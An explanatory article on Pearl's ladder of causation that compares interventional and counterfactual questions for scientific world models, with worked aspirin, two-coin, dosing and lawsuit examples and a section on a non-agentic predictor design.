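# Interventional and counterfactual questions in science: which should a scientific world model be built to answer?

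## The three levels of causal question

Causal inference is the branch of statistics and computer science concerned with defining causes and effects and working them out from data. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Associational questions are about what we can infer from one observation about another. Interventional questions are about what will happen if we do something. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something about it had been different. Pearl calls these levels the rungs of the ladder of causation. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues renamed the ladder the Pearl Causal Hierarchy in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, and papers often write its levels as L1, L2 and L3.

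The ladder matters to people who build scientific world models, which are computer models of systems such as cells, fluids and climates. A biologist might ask a model of a cell an interventional question, such as what will happen to cells of a certain line if she switches off a gene, and then check the prediction in the laboratory. She might also ask a counterfactual question, such as whether one particular cell, which died after she switched the gene off, would have lived had she left the gene alone. She cannot repeat the experiment on that cell. Researchers disagree about which kind of question a scientific model should be built to answer.

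### World models

A world model infers the state of some part of the world and predicts how that state will change, usually given an action. In Live Science's *'World models' are the future of AI, but how do they work?*, the researcher Yunzhu Li defines one as any system capable of "action-conditioned future prediction". The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed an early form of the idea in 1943, when he suggested that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds. The current usage dates from *World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, and usually refers to neural networks that learn from data.

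*Medical world models* (2026), a review, writes the core of a world model as p(s′ | s, a), the probability of each possible next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. The state need not be the raw observation. For a patient, it might be a compact set of numbers that a network computes from scans and records, and the action is a course of treatment.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, extends this scheme to science. Whereas a robot's model predicts the next state from a state and an action, a scientific world model predicts a future state or response from a scientific state and an intervention or condition. In chemistry, the state may include the molecules present and how far a reaction has gone. In biology, the intervention may be a drug or an altered gene. Some existing systems fit only part of the scheme. GraphCast, a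 weather model, repeatedly predicts the next state of the global atmosphere from the current one, but it does not choose interventions, so the Shanghai team classes it as a scientific simulator and not as a full agentic world model. *A World Model of the Virtual Cell* makes a more ambitious proposal, that biologists simulate any combination of interventions on a digital cell instead of working by trial and error in cell culture.

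However, the notation p(s′ | s, a) is ambiguous about whether someone set the action or only observed it. The two cases can lead to very different predictions, and distinguishing them requires a more explicit model.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable's value from its causes and from background factors. The background factors, written U and also called exogenous variables or noise, are the influences that nobody has measured. A probability distribution over them completes the model. Drawing the background factors at random and working through the equations from causes to effects generates one case. Over many cases, the resulting frequencies are those an observer should expect to see.

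The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses an example about headaches and aspirin that can illustrate all three levels. The numbers here are invented. Half of all headaches are severe and half are mild. People take aspirin for 80 per cent of severe headaches and 20 per cent of mild ones. A severe headache clears within the hour in 40 per cent of cases with aspirin and 20 per cent without. For a mild headache, the figures are 80 and 60 per cent. Aspirin therefore raises the chance of relief by 20 percentage points in both groups. Out of 100 headaches, an observer would count the following:

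| Headache | Number | Took aspirin | Of these, cleared | Took nothing | Of these, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50 | 40 | 16 | 10 | 2 |
| Mild | 50 | 10 | 8 | 40 | 24 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 24 | 50 | 26 |

We can turn this into a structural causal model by giving each person three background factors, each a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first determines how bad the headache is, with a number below 0.5 making it severe. The second determines whether the person takes aspirin, which they do if the number is below 0.8 for a severe headache or below 0.2 for a mild one. The third, U_R, determines whether the headache clears, which it does if U_R is below the success rate for that severity and treatment. A headache therefore clears more easily in a person with a low U_R. Given these three numbers, the equations determine everything about the case.

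U_R stands for everything else about the person that affects recovery. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021), which discusses the same construction for a patient who took the drug Lipitor and developed diabetes, calls this "a collection that may not be easy to comprehend, let alone specify".

### The calculation at each rung

On the rung of association, we calculate by conditioning, which means keeping the cases that match what we saw and counting the outcomes among them. Of the 50 people who took aspirin, 24 lost their headache, so P(cleared | aspirin) is 48 per cent. Of the 50 who took nothing, 26 lost theirs, so P(cleared | no aspirin) is 52 per cent. These are correct predictions about people we observe, but they are a bad reason to avoid aspirin, because the people who took it had worse headaches to begin with.

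We write interventions with the do-operator. do(X = x) means that something outside the system sets X to x, so X no longer takes its value from its usual causes. In the model, we replace the equation for X with X = x and leave the other equations alone. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) calls this a hard intervention. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) defines a soft intervention as a change to an equation that keeps at least one of its inputs. For example, a leaflet might make everyone more likely to take aspirin, while severity still affects who takes it.

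For the headaches, do(aspirin) means that all 100 people take it. Of the 50 severe headaches 20 clear, and of the 50 mild ones 40 clear, so P(cleared | do(aspirin)) is 60 per cent. Under do(no aspirin), 10 severe and 30 mild headaches clear, or 40 per cent. The comparison now shows aspirin's true benefit, 20 percentage points. A randomised trial performs the same surgery physically, since a coin toss replaces the patient's own choice.

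Suppose a developer trains a world model on records of people who chose their own treatment, and the records do not include severity. The model will learn the 48 and 52 per cent, and p(s′ | s, a) will be an association, however accurate the model becomes. If the developer instead trains it on randomised treatments, or includes severity in the state, the same formula gives the effect of an intervention.

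Questions on the counterfactual rung are about one unit, meaning the single thing or episode that the cause acts on. For example, someone took aspirin and her headache cleared. Would it have cleared without the aspirin? The 40 per cent figure for people without aspirin does not settle this, because we also know that she was the sort of person to take aspirin that day and that she recovered. Pearl's procedure for answering such questions has three steps.

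1. Abduction: use the evidence to update the background factors. The table has 24 people who took aspirin and recovered, 16 with severe headaches and 8 with mild ones. She is therefore twice as likely to have had a severe headache as a mild one. If it was severe, her U_R lies somewhere below 0.4. If it was mild, her U_R lies somewhere below 0.8.
2. Action: change the model. Replace the equation for taking aspirin with "no aspirin".
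3. Prediction: run the altered equations with the updated background factors. A severe headache clears without aspirin only if U_R is below 0.2, which holds for half the range below 0.4, or 8 of the 16. A mild one clears if U_R is below 0.6, which holds for 6 of the 8.

So 14 of the 24, or 58 per cent, would have recovered without the pill, and the chance that the aspirin made the difference for her is 42 per cent. In symbols, Y_x is the value that Y would take in the same unit if X were x, and P(Y_x | e) is its distribution given the evidence e. It is an average of what the altered model yields over the background factors, weighted by how well each setting of them fits e:

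P(Y_x | e) = Σ_u P(Y | do(X = x), U = u) · P(U = u | e)

This is a claim about her rather than about people like her because the background factors stay the same on both sides of the comparison. The Shanghai team calls this the same-world constraint and illustrates it with a robot picking up an object. If we ask how the object would have moved had the robot gripped it from another side, its path may change, but its mass and friction must stay the same. Comparing two simulated runs that also differ in friction does not isolate the effect of the grip, even if both runs are realistic.

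Philosophers had accounts of counterfactuals before Pearl. David Lewis judged a counterfactual by whether its "then" clause holds in the closest possible world where its "if" clause is true. *Counterfactual quantum measurements* (2026) notes that Pearl's method needs no measure of closeness between worlds, because the modeller specifies the hypothetical by changing a mechanism. This requires the modeller to have the mechanisms.

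Answering a counterfactual question takes more information than predicting an intervention. To get the 60 and 40 per cent, we needed only the success rates for each severity and treatment. To get the 58 per cent, we also needed the rule that a single number, U_R, governs a person's recovery both with aspirin and without it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) makes the same distinction. A causal Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes together with the probability of each variable given its causes, is enough for interventions, but counterfactuals require the underlying deterministic relationships, and usually a structural causal model to express them.

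The rule about U_R is a cross-world assumption: it specifies how one unit's outcomes under two incompatible conditions are related, and changing it changes the answer. Suppose instead that each person has two unrelated numbers, one that decides recovery with aspirin and another that decides recovery without it. All the success rates stay the same, and so does the expected result of any trial. But once we know how severe a person's headache was, their recovery with aspirin gives no further information about whether they would have recovered without it. Of our 24 people, 20 per cent of the 16 with severe headaches would have recovered anyway, as would 60 per cent of the 8 with mild ones. That is 8 of the 24, or 33 per cent, compared with 58 per cent under the earlier rule.

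### Two coins

In a smaller example, the disagreement is as large as it can be. Let X and U be independent fair coins, each 0 or 1. In model A, Y = U. In model B, Y = X xor U, so Y is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match. Suppose X = 1 means that a patient takes a pill and Y = 1 means that she recovers. In model A the pill does nothing. In model B it cures every patient who would have stayed ill without it and prevents recovery in every patient who would have recovered without it.

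| X | U | Y in model A | Y in model B | Y if X had been 0 (both models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The four rows are equally likely. In both models, each combination of X and Y occurs a quarter of the time, so observational data cannot distinguish the models. Experiments cannot distinguish them either. Under do(X = 0), both models give Y = U, so Y is 1 half the time. Under do(X = 1), model A still gives Y = U and model B gives the opposite of U, but because U is equally likely to be 0 or 1, Y is 1 half the time in both. Setting Y leaves X equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both models. A trial of any size would show that the pill has no average effect.

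Suppose a patient took the pill and recovered, so X = 1 and Y = 1. The counterfactual question is how likely she would have been to stay ill without it. In model A, Y equals U, so abduction gives U = 1. Setting X to 0 leaves Y at 1, so the probability is 0. In model B, Y is 1 only when the coins X and U differ, so abduction gives U = 0. Setting X to 0 then gives Y = 0, so the probability is 1, the opposite of model A's answer.

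Pearl used an example of this kind, and *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) retells it as a bet. In one version, the player wins by guessing a coin toss correctly. In the other, the guess has no effect and the player wins whenever the coin lands heads. In both versions, the player wins half of all bets whatever they guess. After a win, a different guess would have lost the bet in the first version but made no difference in the second. Such gaps are not limited to artificial examples. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost all structural causal models, information from the lower levels is not enough to answer every question at the higher levels.

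### Loose and strict senses of "counterfactual"

Papers on AI often call any "what if" question counterfactual, including those at the level of intervention. Pearl's own writing shows why this mistake is easy to make. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he notes that a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer interventional ones, and he rephrases a question about doubling a price as "What would happen had the price been twice its current value?" The wording is counterfactual, but an ordinary experiment with prices would answer the question.

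Interventional and counterfactual queries are more safely distinguished by the evidence used in the calculation. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes interventional queries as typically prospective and counterfactual ones as retrospective. An interventional query starts from what we know before acting. A counterfactual query in the strict sense also uses what happened afterwards in the same case to infer that case's background factors. If a model skips this inference, the Shanghai team writes, its counterfactual rollout is "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

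By this test, *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (2026) is about interventions despite its title. An emulator is a fast learned substitute for a scientific simulation or system, and the paper aims to recover, from observational data, the distribution of the system's variables under do(S = s) for a chosen setting s. The prediction is not conditioned on the outcome of any individual run. An experiment could check such a prediction, and it can be exactly what a scientist needs. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses "counterfactual" strictly, and notes that a line of work in computer vision departed from this usage by giving the name "counterfactual world modeling" to masked prediction, in which a network fills in hidden parts of a scene. It also classes ordinary action-conditioned world models as interventional, because they estimate the average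 response to an action, and even perfect averages do not determine the effect on an individual.

Both senses occur in *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (2025), from the Stanford NeuroAI Lab. The team trained a network on internet video to predict any patch of a frame from any other patches. In one demonstration, they show it two frames of a bowling ball approaching a pin, and it predicts that the pin falls. When they shift the ball sideways in the second frame, it predicts that the ball misses. They call this second prediction counterfactual. But the calculation uses only the frames before impact, not the outcome of the real shot, so on the strict definition it is a prediction under intervention.

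Later in the paper, the team distinguishes "mere" hypotheticals from true counterfactuals, using two of their own methods as examples. To find the objects in a single still image, they copy a small patch of the picture to a shifted position in an imagined next frame and see which other pixels the network moves with it. This is a hypothetical because the input doesn't show what happened next, and much remains uncertain. For example, the network may reasonably predict that a laptop slides across a table when somebody has glued it down.

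Their method for tracking motion instead answers a counterfactual question about a particular clip, namely where a dot would have ended up if it had been there. The team adds a tiny dot to one spot in the first frame of a real clip and compares the network's predictions for the second frame with and without it. The place where the predictions differ most is where the dot has moved. The network also receives some randomly chosen patches of the real second frame, which reveal how the objects actually moved and so serve as the abduction step. The team has to limit these patches, because a real patch from the exact spot where the dot should land shows no dot and so contradicts the hypothetical. To deal with this, they average over different random choices of patches.

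The Stanford team's definition differs slightly from Pearl's. The team does not draw a sharp line between conditioning and the do-operator, and it counts a causal inference as counterfactual when the factual information greatly reduces or removes uncertainty about the effect of the hypothetical change. Low uncertainty does not guarantee a right answer. In the two-coin example, the evidence X = 1, Y = 1 removes all uncertainty in both model A and model B, yet they give different answers. The dot raises a similar problem. The real patches can establish how a surface moved, but the network has to supply the assumption that a dot would have moved with it. The team acknowledges that the network might instead treat the dot as dirt on the camera lens, which stays still while everything behind it moves.

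## The case for aiming at interventions

A counterfactual answer can depend on an assumption that no experiment can check. Some researchers conclude that science should aim one rung lower and predict what happens when somebody acts. No single text makes the whole case for building scientific world models this way, but a strong version of it has four premises, which different people hold:

1. A counterfactual state is often undefined, whereas a prepared state with a specified intervention is not.
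2. Experiments can check predictions about interventions, but in general they cannot check answers to counterfactual questions.
3. Predicting interventions is a demanding target that present models have not met.
4. Choosing actions and designing experiments requires only predictions about interventions.

If all four are true, work on counterfactual questions yields answers that nobody can check or needs, while models still get interventional questions wrong.

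Dawid (2000) argued in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* that assumptions about counterfactuals are untestable and unnecessary for predicting the effects of an action. The doctoral thesis *Towards Realistic Models of Change* makes the more general point that each rung of the ladder of causation requires stronger assumptions than the one below, and that many of these assumptions are not directly testable.

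The premise about undefined states is close to an old slogan in statistics, "no causation without manipulation", which means that something counts as a cause only if someone could in principle change it. For example, "had the pressure been higher" leaves open whether the gas would have been hotter or there would have been more of it. An experimenter who raises the pressure by heating the gas has specified which.

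Cooper and Velasquez (2026) point out in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* that testing every pair of 100 compounds takes 4,950 experiments. A useful model therefore has to predict the effects of combinations that nobody has tried. It also has to avoid mistaking associations for effects, as in the example where aspirin looked harmful. Defenders of the premise hold that today's models still fail at this, for instance on altered genes absent from their training data.

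### What Dawid called metaphysical

Dawid criticized a common way of setting up causal questions in statistics, in which each patient has two outcomes, Y₁ if she takes the treatment and Y₀ if she does not. We see only one of these outcomes, so we never see the treatment's effect on her, Y₁ − Y₀.

The average effect is easier to estimate. It equals E(Y₁) − E(Y₀), where E is the average over patients. A trial can estimate it by treating one random group, leaving another untreated, and subtracting the untreated group's average outcome from the treated group's. The result doesn't depend on how the two outcomes are related within a single patient.

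That relationship does matter for questions about individuals. De Lara's *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary trial in which patients receive random doses of a drug between 0 and 10. Health scores at each dose follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. Alice received dose 4 and scored 5, far below the average for that dose. What would she have scored at dose 6?

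De Lara gives three structural causal models that agree about every result the trial could produce. In one, patients keep their rank, so someone who does badly at dose 4 does equally badly at dose 6, compared with other patients. In another, ranks reverse between the two doses. In the third, a patient's scores at the two doses have a correlation of about 0.6. His equations give these results:

| Assumption about one patient's scores at the two doses | Average gain from dose 6 over dose 4 | Alice's expected score at dose 6 | Patients who would do worse at dose 6 |
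|---|---|---|---|
| Same rank | 1.9 | 6.9 | None |
| Reversed rank | 1.9 | 12.6 | 17% |
| Correlation of 0.6 | 1.9 | 8.0 | 1.5% |

The trial can establish the average gain, but it gives no information about which score is right for Alice or how many patients the higher dose would harm. An analyst who reports either figure has to choose an assumption that determines it.

Dawid called the pair of outcomes metaphysical for this reason. He objected that our conclusions may depend on assumptions about the pair that we can't test. He proposed a rule, which he named Jeffreys's Law, that if no observation can distinguish two models, they should lead to the same inferences. Pearl (2000) quotes the rule in a published reply, *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*. Under this rule, a statistician may report the average gain of 1.9 but not a score for Alice.

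Dawid also objected to the idea that each patient has a fixed pair of outcomes. He called it fatalistic because it treats a patient's reaction to a treatment as settled before she receives it. If chance plays a part in recovery, there may be no fact about how Alice would have done at dose 6. His view is close to the premise that counterfactual states are often undefined.

### Effects of causes and causes of effects

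Dawid did not reject every question about individuals. He used two questions about aspirin, which Pearl repeats in his reply, to distinguish two kinds of problem. "I have a headache. Will it help if I take aspirin?" is about the effects of causes, while "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" is about the causes of effects.

In the notation of the headache example, the answer to the question about effects is

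P(cleared | do(aspirin)) − P(cleared | do(no aspirin))

Aspirin's average effect on recovery was 20 percentage points whatever we assumed about how one person's recoveries with and without aspirin are related. The probability that aspirin caused a recovery is the probability that the headache would have stayed without the pill, given that the person took it and recovered. That probability was 42 per cent if a single number determines both recoveries and 67 per cent if two unrelated numbers do.

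Dawid considers counterfactual arguments unnecessary and potentially misleading for questions about the effects of causes. He accepts that they are relevant to the causes of effects, but warns that the evidence leaves some ambiguity, which generally disappears only if we have an essentially deterministic theory of the system. Dawid (2014) notes that questions about the causes of effects arise in legal cases, where a court may need to assign responsibility or blame. He also objects there to Pearl's use of the same mathematical machinery for both problems.

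Dawid was writing about statistics in general, so his argument extends to scientific world models only if scientists mostly want to know the effects of causes. This is plausible for someone planning experiments on cells, but less obvious for someone investigating why a particular reactor failed.

### Choosing an action without counterfactuals

Dawid proposed replacing counterfactuals with Bayesian decision analysis. For each available action, the decision maker works out a probability distribution for the outcome if she takes it. She then assigns a loss to each outcome and picks the action with the smallest expected loss.

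For example, suppose someone has a severe headache of a kind that clears within an hour in 40 per cent of cases with aspirin and 20 per cent without. She rates another hour of headache as a loss of 10 and the nuisance of taking a pill as a loss of 1. Her expected loss is 0.6 × 10 + 1 = 7 if she takes the aspirin and 0.8 × 10 = 8 if she doesn't, so she should take it. If the pill upset her stomach and she rated the nuisance at 3, her expected loss from taking it would be 9, so she shouldn't.

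She can get the 40 and 20 per cent from a trial if she regards its participants as exchangeable with herself, meaning she has no reason to expect her result to differ from that of participants who had the same treatment, whether aspirin or nothing. This is a substantial assumption, since the trial may have enrolled only young men, or patients with another kind of headache. But it is an assumption about how similar she is to the participants. The calculation does not use the relationship between one person's outcomes with and without the pill, so she need not take a position on it.

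More than twenty years later, Pearl and others proposed an approach to personalised treatment decisions that uses counterfactuals. Dawid (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, called it "dangerously misguided" and said nobody should use it in practice.

### The parts of a testable question

A prediction about an intervention is not automatically testable. "Switching off this gene kills the cells" is hard to check, because a biologist who saw half the cells survive could say that she had used the wrong cells or waited too short a time. A testable interventional query has four parts:

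- The prepared state is what the experiment starts from, in enough detail that someone else could produce it. For cells, this includes the cell line, the growth medium, the temperature and how crowded the dish is.
- The intervention protocol is what the experimenter does, including how, how strongly and when. Cutting a gene out of the DNA and partly suppressing it are different interventions.
- The readout is what she measures, with which instrument and after how long, such as the share of cells still alive after three days.
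- The predicted distribution gives the probability of each possible reading. The model has to commit itself to this before the experiment.

The protocol needs particular care because the same words can describe different interventions. *CausaLab* (2026) is a simulated laboratory for testing AI agents as scientists. An agent sees measurements of crystals, sets one property of a crystal, receives a new measurement and revises its hypothesis about which properties influence which. Finally, it has to predict the frequency of another crystal that it cannot intervene on.

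When the agent asks for a property to have the value v, the simulator does not force it to v. It replaces only the base term in the property's equation and leaves the influence of other properties in place:

X ← v + Σ w_p · p

Here p runs over the properties that influence X, and w_p is the strength of each influence. Suppose one property influences X with strength 2 and has the value 3. If the agent asks for 5, X becomes 5 + 2 × 3 = 11. A hard intervention would cut the incoming influences and set X to 5. An agent that assumed hard interventions would therefore misread its results, even with a perfect model of the crystals.

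Another difficulty is that a single observation rarely refutes a predicted probability. If a model predicts that 30 per cent of cells will die, one cell's death does not show that the model is wrong. Dawid, in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, bases his account of testing on what Émile Borel called the single law of chance, which is that events of very small probability do not happen. If 900 of 1,000 independently treated cells die, we should reject the model, because it made that outcome practically impossible.

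We can apply this test to interventions because we can prepare the same state repeatedly, but we usually can't apply it to counterfactuals. No matter how many patients take the pill, we never observe what would have happened in the same episodes without it, so we have no outcomes against which to score the counterfactual probabilities.

### "Would this patient have recovered?"

A supporter of the interventional view has to offer something to the doctor who asks whether a particular patient would have recovered without treatment. The usual offer is a related question with a testable answer:

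P(Y | do(x), z)

Here Y is recovery, x is the alternative treatment and z is everything the doctor knew about the patient beforehand. The question becomes how often patients like her would recover if doctors gave them x. To check this, researchers can recruit patients who match z, assign their treatments at random and count how many of those given x recover.

The information in z must come from before the treatment, because researchers have to be able to select patients by z before deciding what to give them. This rules out the patient's actual outcome and anything else the treatment may have changed, such as her temperature an hour later.

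Suppose a woman with a severe headache took aspirin and recovered. The interventional answer is that 20 per cent of people with severe headaches recover without aspirin. The counterfactual answer, the probability that she would have recovered without it, is 50 per cent if the same number, U_R, determines her recovery with and without the pill, and 20 per cent if each case has its own, unrelated number.

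The gap between the two questions therefore depends on how much the doctor learns about the patient from the outcome. If a blood test could measure U_R in advance, the doctor would include the result in z, and the interventional question would have a definite yes-or-no answer. The counterfactual question would have the same answer, because her recovery would tell the doctor nothing new. This is why Dawid made an exception for deterministic theories. In these theories, the starting state and the treatment together fix the outcome, so a prediction for patients exactly like her also answers the counterfactual question about her.

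On the interventional view, then, people who want answers about individuals should measure more before acting. Each measurement narrows the group of similar patients, and an experiment can check whether the predictions for that group are right. The drawback is that a doctor looking back at a finished case has to ignore what happened, even if she is sure it is informative.

### Designing experiments

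An experimenter usually wants a result that will distinguish between hypotheses. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that King's project built to study yeast genes. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logic and automatically chose experiments that would distinguish between them. It then ran the experiments with laboratory robotics and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

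An experimenter can choose between experiments by comparing what rival hypotheses predict for each intervention, without any counterfactual predictions. Suppose two hypotheses about a gene are equally likely. Under one, yeast without the gene will grow in 90 per cent of wells that lack a certain nutrient, and under the other, in 10 per cent. If she fills one well and the yeast grows, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50 to 90 per cent. If both hypotheses had predicted growth in half the wells, the result would not have changed the probabilities. No experiment on the pill would help her choose between the two coin models, because they make the same predictions for every intervention on it.

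Cooper and Velasquez write that "scientific progress depends on Rung-2 interventions", because observations alone often cannot reveal which variable causes which. They add that someone designing an experiment needs a forward model, which predicts what will happen if she sets a variable to a given value. How well she chooses depends on how good those predictions are.

Their system, ACE, learns to choose experiments on simulated causal systems. At each step, a small language model receives a description of the causal graph, the current errors and recent experiments, and proposes four interventions, such as do(X2 = 1.3). The system scores them, mainly by how much each would improve a separate learner's estimates of the causal mechanisms, and runs the best one. It also trains the language model to prefer the best proposal to the worst.

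With five variables, the learning system's median total error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard Bayesian method given the same number of interventions. With 30 variables, its error was 1.95, compared with about 5.80 for choosing interventions at random. Without being instructed to, the system came to spend 99.8 per cent of its interventions on the direct causes of variables that have more than one cause. This makes sense, because learning how several causes combine requires varying each of them.

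These results show that interventional data can be enough for learning mechanisms when the causal graph is already known, as it is in ACE. They don't show whether counterfactual reasoning would help, since none of the compared methods used it. To score its four candidates, ACE runs each one on the simulated system and gives the data to a copy of the learner. In a physical laboratory, this would mean doing four experiments to choose one, unless a model could make interventional predictions accurate enough to replace them. According to the third premise, present models can't yet do this.

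### A predictor that models its own announcements

Bengio's Scientist AI programme uses interventional questions for another purpose. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of an AI system that answers questions about the world without pursuing goals in it. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement y and context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. Training pushes these estimates towards the probabilities that follow from a fixed dataset and a broad prior over causal models.

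The difficulty is that a prediction can change what it predicts. For example, a price forecast may move the market. The team therefore requires that the Predictor correctly answer questions of the form

Q(y | x, do(Q̃(a | b) = q))

Q̃(a | b) is the answer the system releases when asked how likely a is, given b. The whole expression is the probability of y, given x, if the system were to announce q as that answer.

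The do-operator keeps the Predictor from treating its own announcements as evidence. Suppose the system announces a 90 per cent chance that a bank will fail this month. People who trust the system will infer that the bank's accounts look bad. If the Predictor made the same inference, merely evaluating a possible announcement would raise its estimate that the accounts are bad. When it treats the announcement as an intervention, its estimates about the accounts stay the same, and it predicts only what the announcement would cause, such as depositors withdrawing their money. Under the team's rule, adding an announcement in this form may change the Predictor's estimates about the future but not about the past.

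An announcement q is consistent if the Predictor would still give that probability after taking the announcement's effects into account:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

Several probabilities may be correct once announced, or none may be. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. Announcing 10 per cent would discourage everyone and make that figure correct, but 90 per cent would also be correct if announced. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to a separate program, the scaffold, which follows written criteria that people can audit. Heitzig would rather remove the choice by having the system report a set of probabilities that a fixed rule determines.

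Earlier proposals in the same programme had the system answer only questions labelled counterfactual, such as how likely an event is if nobody ever sees the answer. Heitzig objects that this describes a situation that won't occur, because somebody is about to read the answer. But even this question is interventional in the strict sense, because nobody has yet observed an outcome from which to infer background factors. Heitzig's proposal and the earlier ones differ over whether the specified intervention should be releasing a particular answer or releasing none.

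The Scientist AI work offers only limited support for the general claim that scientific world models should aim at interventions. Bengio and colleagues present requirements and proofs but not a trained Predictor. They suggest training and checking one on interventional questions by creating small cases in which a prediction affects its own outcome and adding the results to the data. But they use interventions to keep predictions coherent and to avoid training a system that steers events. They do not argue against counterfactuals, and their framework uses structural causal models, which include the noise terms needed to answer counterfactual questions as well.

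## The case for aiming at counterfactuals

A doctor who follows the interventional view has to set aside the outcome when she reviews a finished case, but opponents of that view think the outcome is often the most informative evidence she has. Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, calls counterfactuals the "building blocks of scientific thinking" and of legal and moral reasoning.

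Explaining an event usually means finding out what made the difference to it. If a company's sales rise after a tax break, its managers may want to know whether the tax break caused the rise. A trial that gave the tax break to a random half of companies would establish its average effect, but not whether this company's sales would have risen anyway. Blame also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Pearl describes the rule in civil courts: a defendant is responsible for an injury if, but for the defendant's action, it probably would not have happened. Similarly, a gambler who wins by guessing a coin toss deserves credit for the guess only if another guess would have lost.

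Experimental averages cannot capture these differences. Someone with every experimental result from the two-coin example still couldn't tell whether the pill caused a particular recovery.

A counterfactual model can also use evidence about a single case. In Pearl's example, we know the salary of Joe, who spent two years at college, and want to know what he would earn if he had stayed another year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a salary is $20,000 plus $5,000 for each year of college, plus a personal amount that averages zero and covers talent, luck and everything else. Joe earns $45,000, which is $15,000 more than the average for two years of college. With a third year and the same personal amount, he would earn $50,000. The interventional prediction for a random person with three years of college is $35,000. The higher figure takes Joe's actual salary into account, but it depends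 on the cross-world assumption that his personal amount would not have changed.

### Four counterfactual quantities

Researchers have named several recurring counterfactual quantities. In the formulas below, x means the cause occurred and x′ means it did not, while y means the effect occurred and y′ means it did not. Z is a variable through which the cause acts on the effect. The definitions of necessity and sufficiency follow *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013).

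- The probability of necessity is P(Y_x′ = y′ | x, y), the probability that the effect would not have happened without the cause, given that both happened. For example, a court may need to know how likely it is that a patient who took a drug and died would have lived without it.
- The probability of sufficiency is P(Y_x = y | x′, y′), the probability that the cause would have produced the effect, given that neither happened. For example, a health official may want to know how likely a healthy person who has avoided a chemical would have been to fall ill after exposure to it.
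- The effect of treatment on the treated depends on P(Y_x′ = y | x), the distribution of outcomes that people who received a treatment would have had without it. For example, a government may want to know what graduates of a job-training programme would have earned if they had never enrolled.
- The natural direct effect is E[Y(x, Z_x′)] − E[Y_x′], the average change in the outcome if we introduce the cause but keep Z, for each unit, at the value it would have had without the cause. For example, a drug company may want to know how well its drug would work if patients took only as much aspirin as they would without the drug.

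For someone who took aspirin and recovered, the probability of necessity we calculated earlier was 42 or 67 per cent, depending on how we assumed that person's outcomes with and without aspirin are related.

The effect of treatment on the treated can be much easier to find. Of the 50 people in the headache example who took aspirin, 40 had severe headaches and 10 had mild ones. Without aspirin, 20 per cent of the severe headaches and 60 per cent of the mild ones would have cleared, or 14 out of 50. That is 28 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if nobody in the whole population took aspirin, because the people who chose aspirin had worse headaches. The calculation uses the formula

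P(Y_x′ = y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x′, z) · P(z | x)

where z is the severity of the headache. It requires no rule about how one person's outcomes with and without aspirin are related. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Effects of Treatment on the Treated*, prove that this formula is correct whenever adjusting for z removes the confounding between treatment and outcome. They still place the quantity on the counterfactual rung because it combines the treatment that people actually chose with the outcome they would have had under another. Some experiments can even sample it directly.

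### A lawsuit and a decision

Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit to show how an experimental average can mislead a court. A plaintiff sues a drug's manufacturer over the death of Mr. A, who took the drug to relieve a symptom. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients on the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 without it. The manufacturer concludes that the drug does little harm. If we used only the trial and assumed that the drug never prevents a death, we would attribute 2 of every 16 deaths among its users to the drug, or 12.5 per cent.

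The plaintiff produces records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Among 1,000 users, 2 died, and among 1,000 non-users, 28 died. Combined with the trial, these records show that the drug killed both users who died. According to the trial, 14 in every 1,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug, which makes 28 of the 2,000 in the records. The 28 non-users who died account for all of these deaths, so none of the users would have died without the drug. The drug looks protective in the records evidently because terminally ill patients had avoided it.

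In symbols, the probability of necessity is at least

[P(y) − P(Y_x′ = y)] / P(x, y) = (0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1

This argument makes no cross-world assumption, but it does assume that the trial and the records describe the same population without sampling error. The conclusion is also fragile. If 15 of every 1,000 untreated patients in the trial had died, the lower bound would fall from 1 to 0, and we could conclude nothing about Mr. A from the two sources together. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that they contrived the numbers.

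A supporter of the interventional view could reply that a better trial would have found the same thing, by recruiting patients who were about to take the drug and withholding it from half of them. With these numbers, nobody in the untreated half would die. Tian and Pearl's method gets the answer from existing data, which matters to a court that cannot order a new clinical trial.

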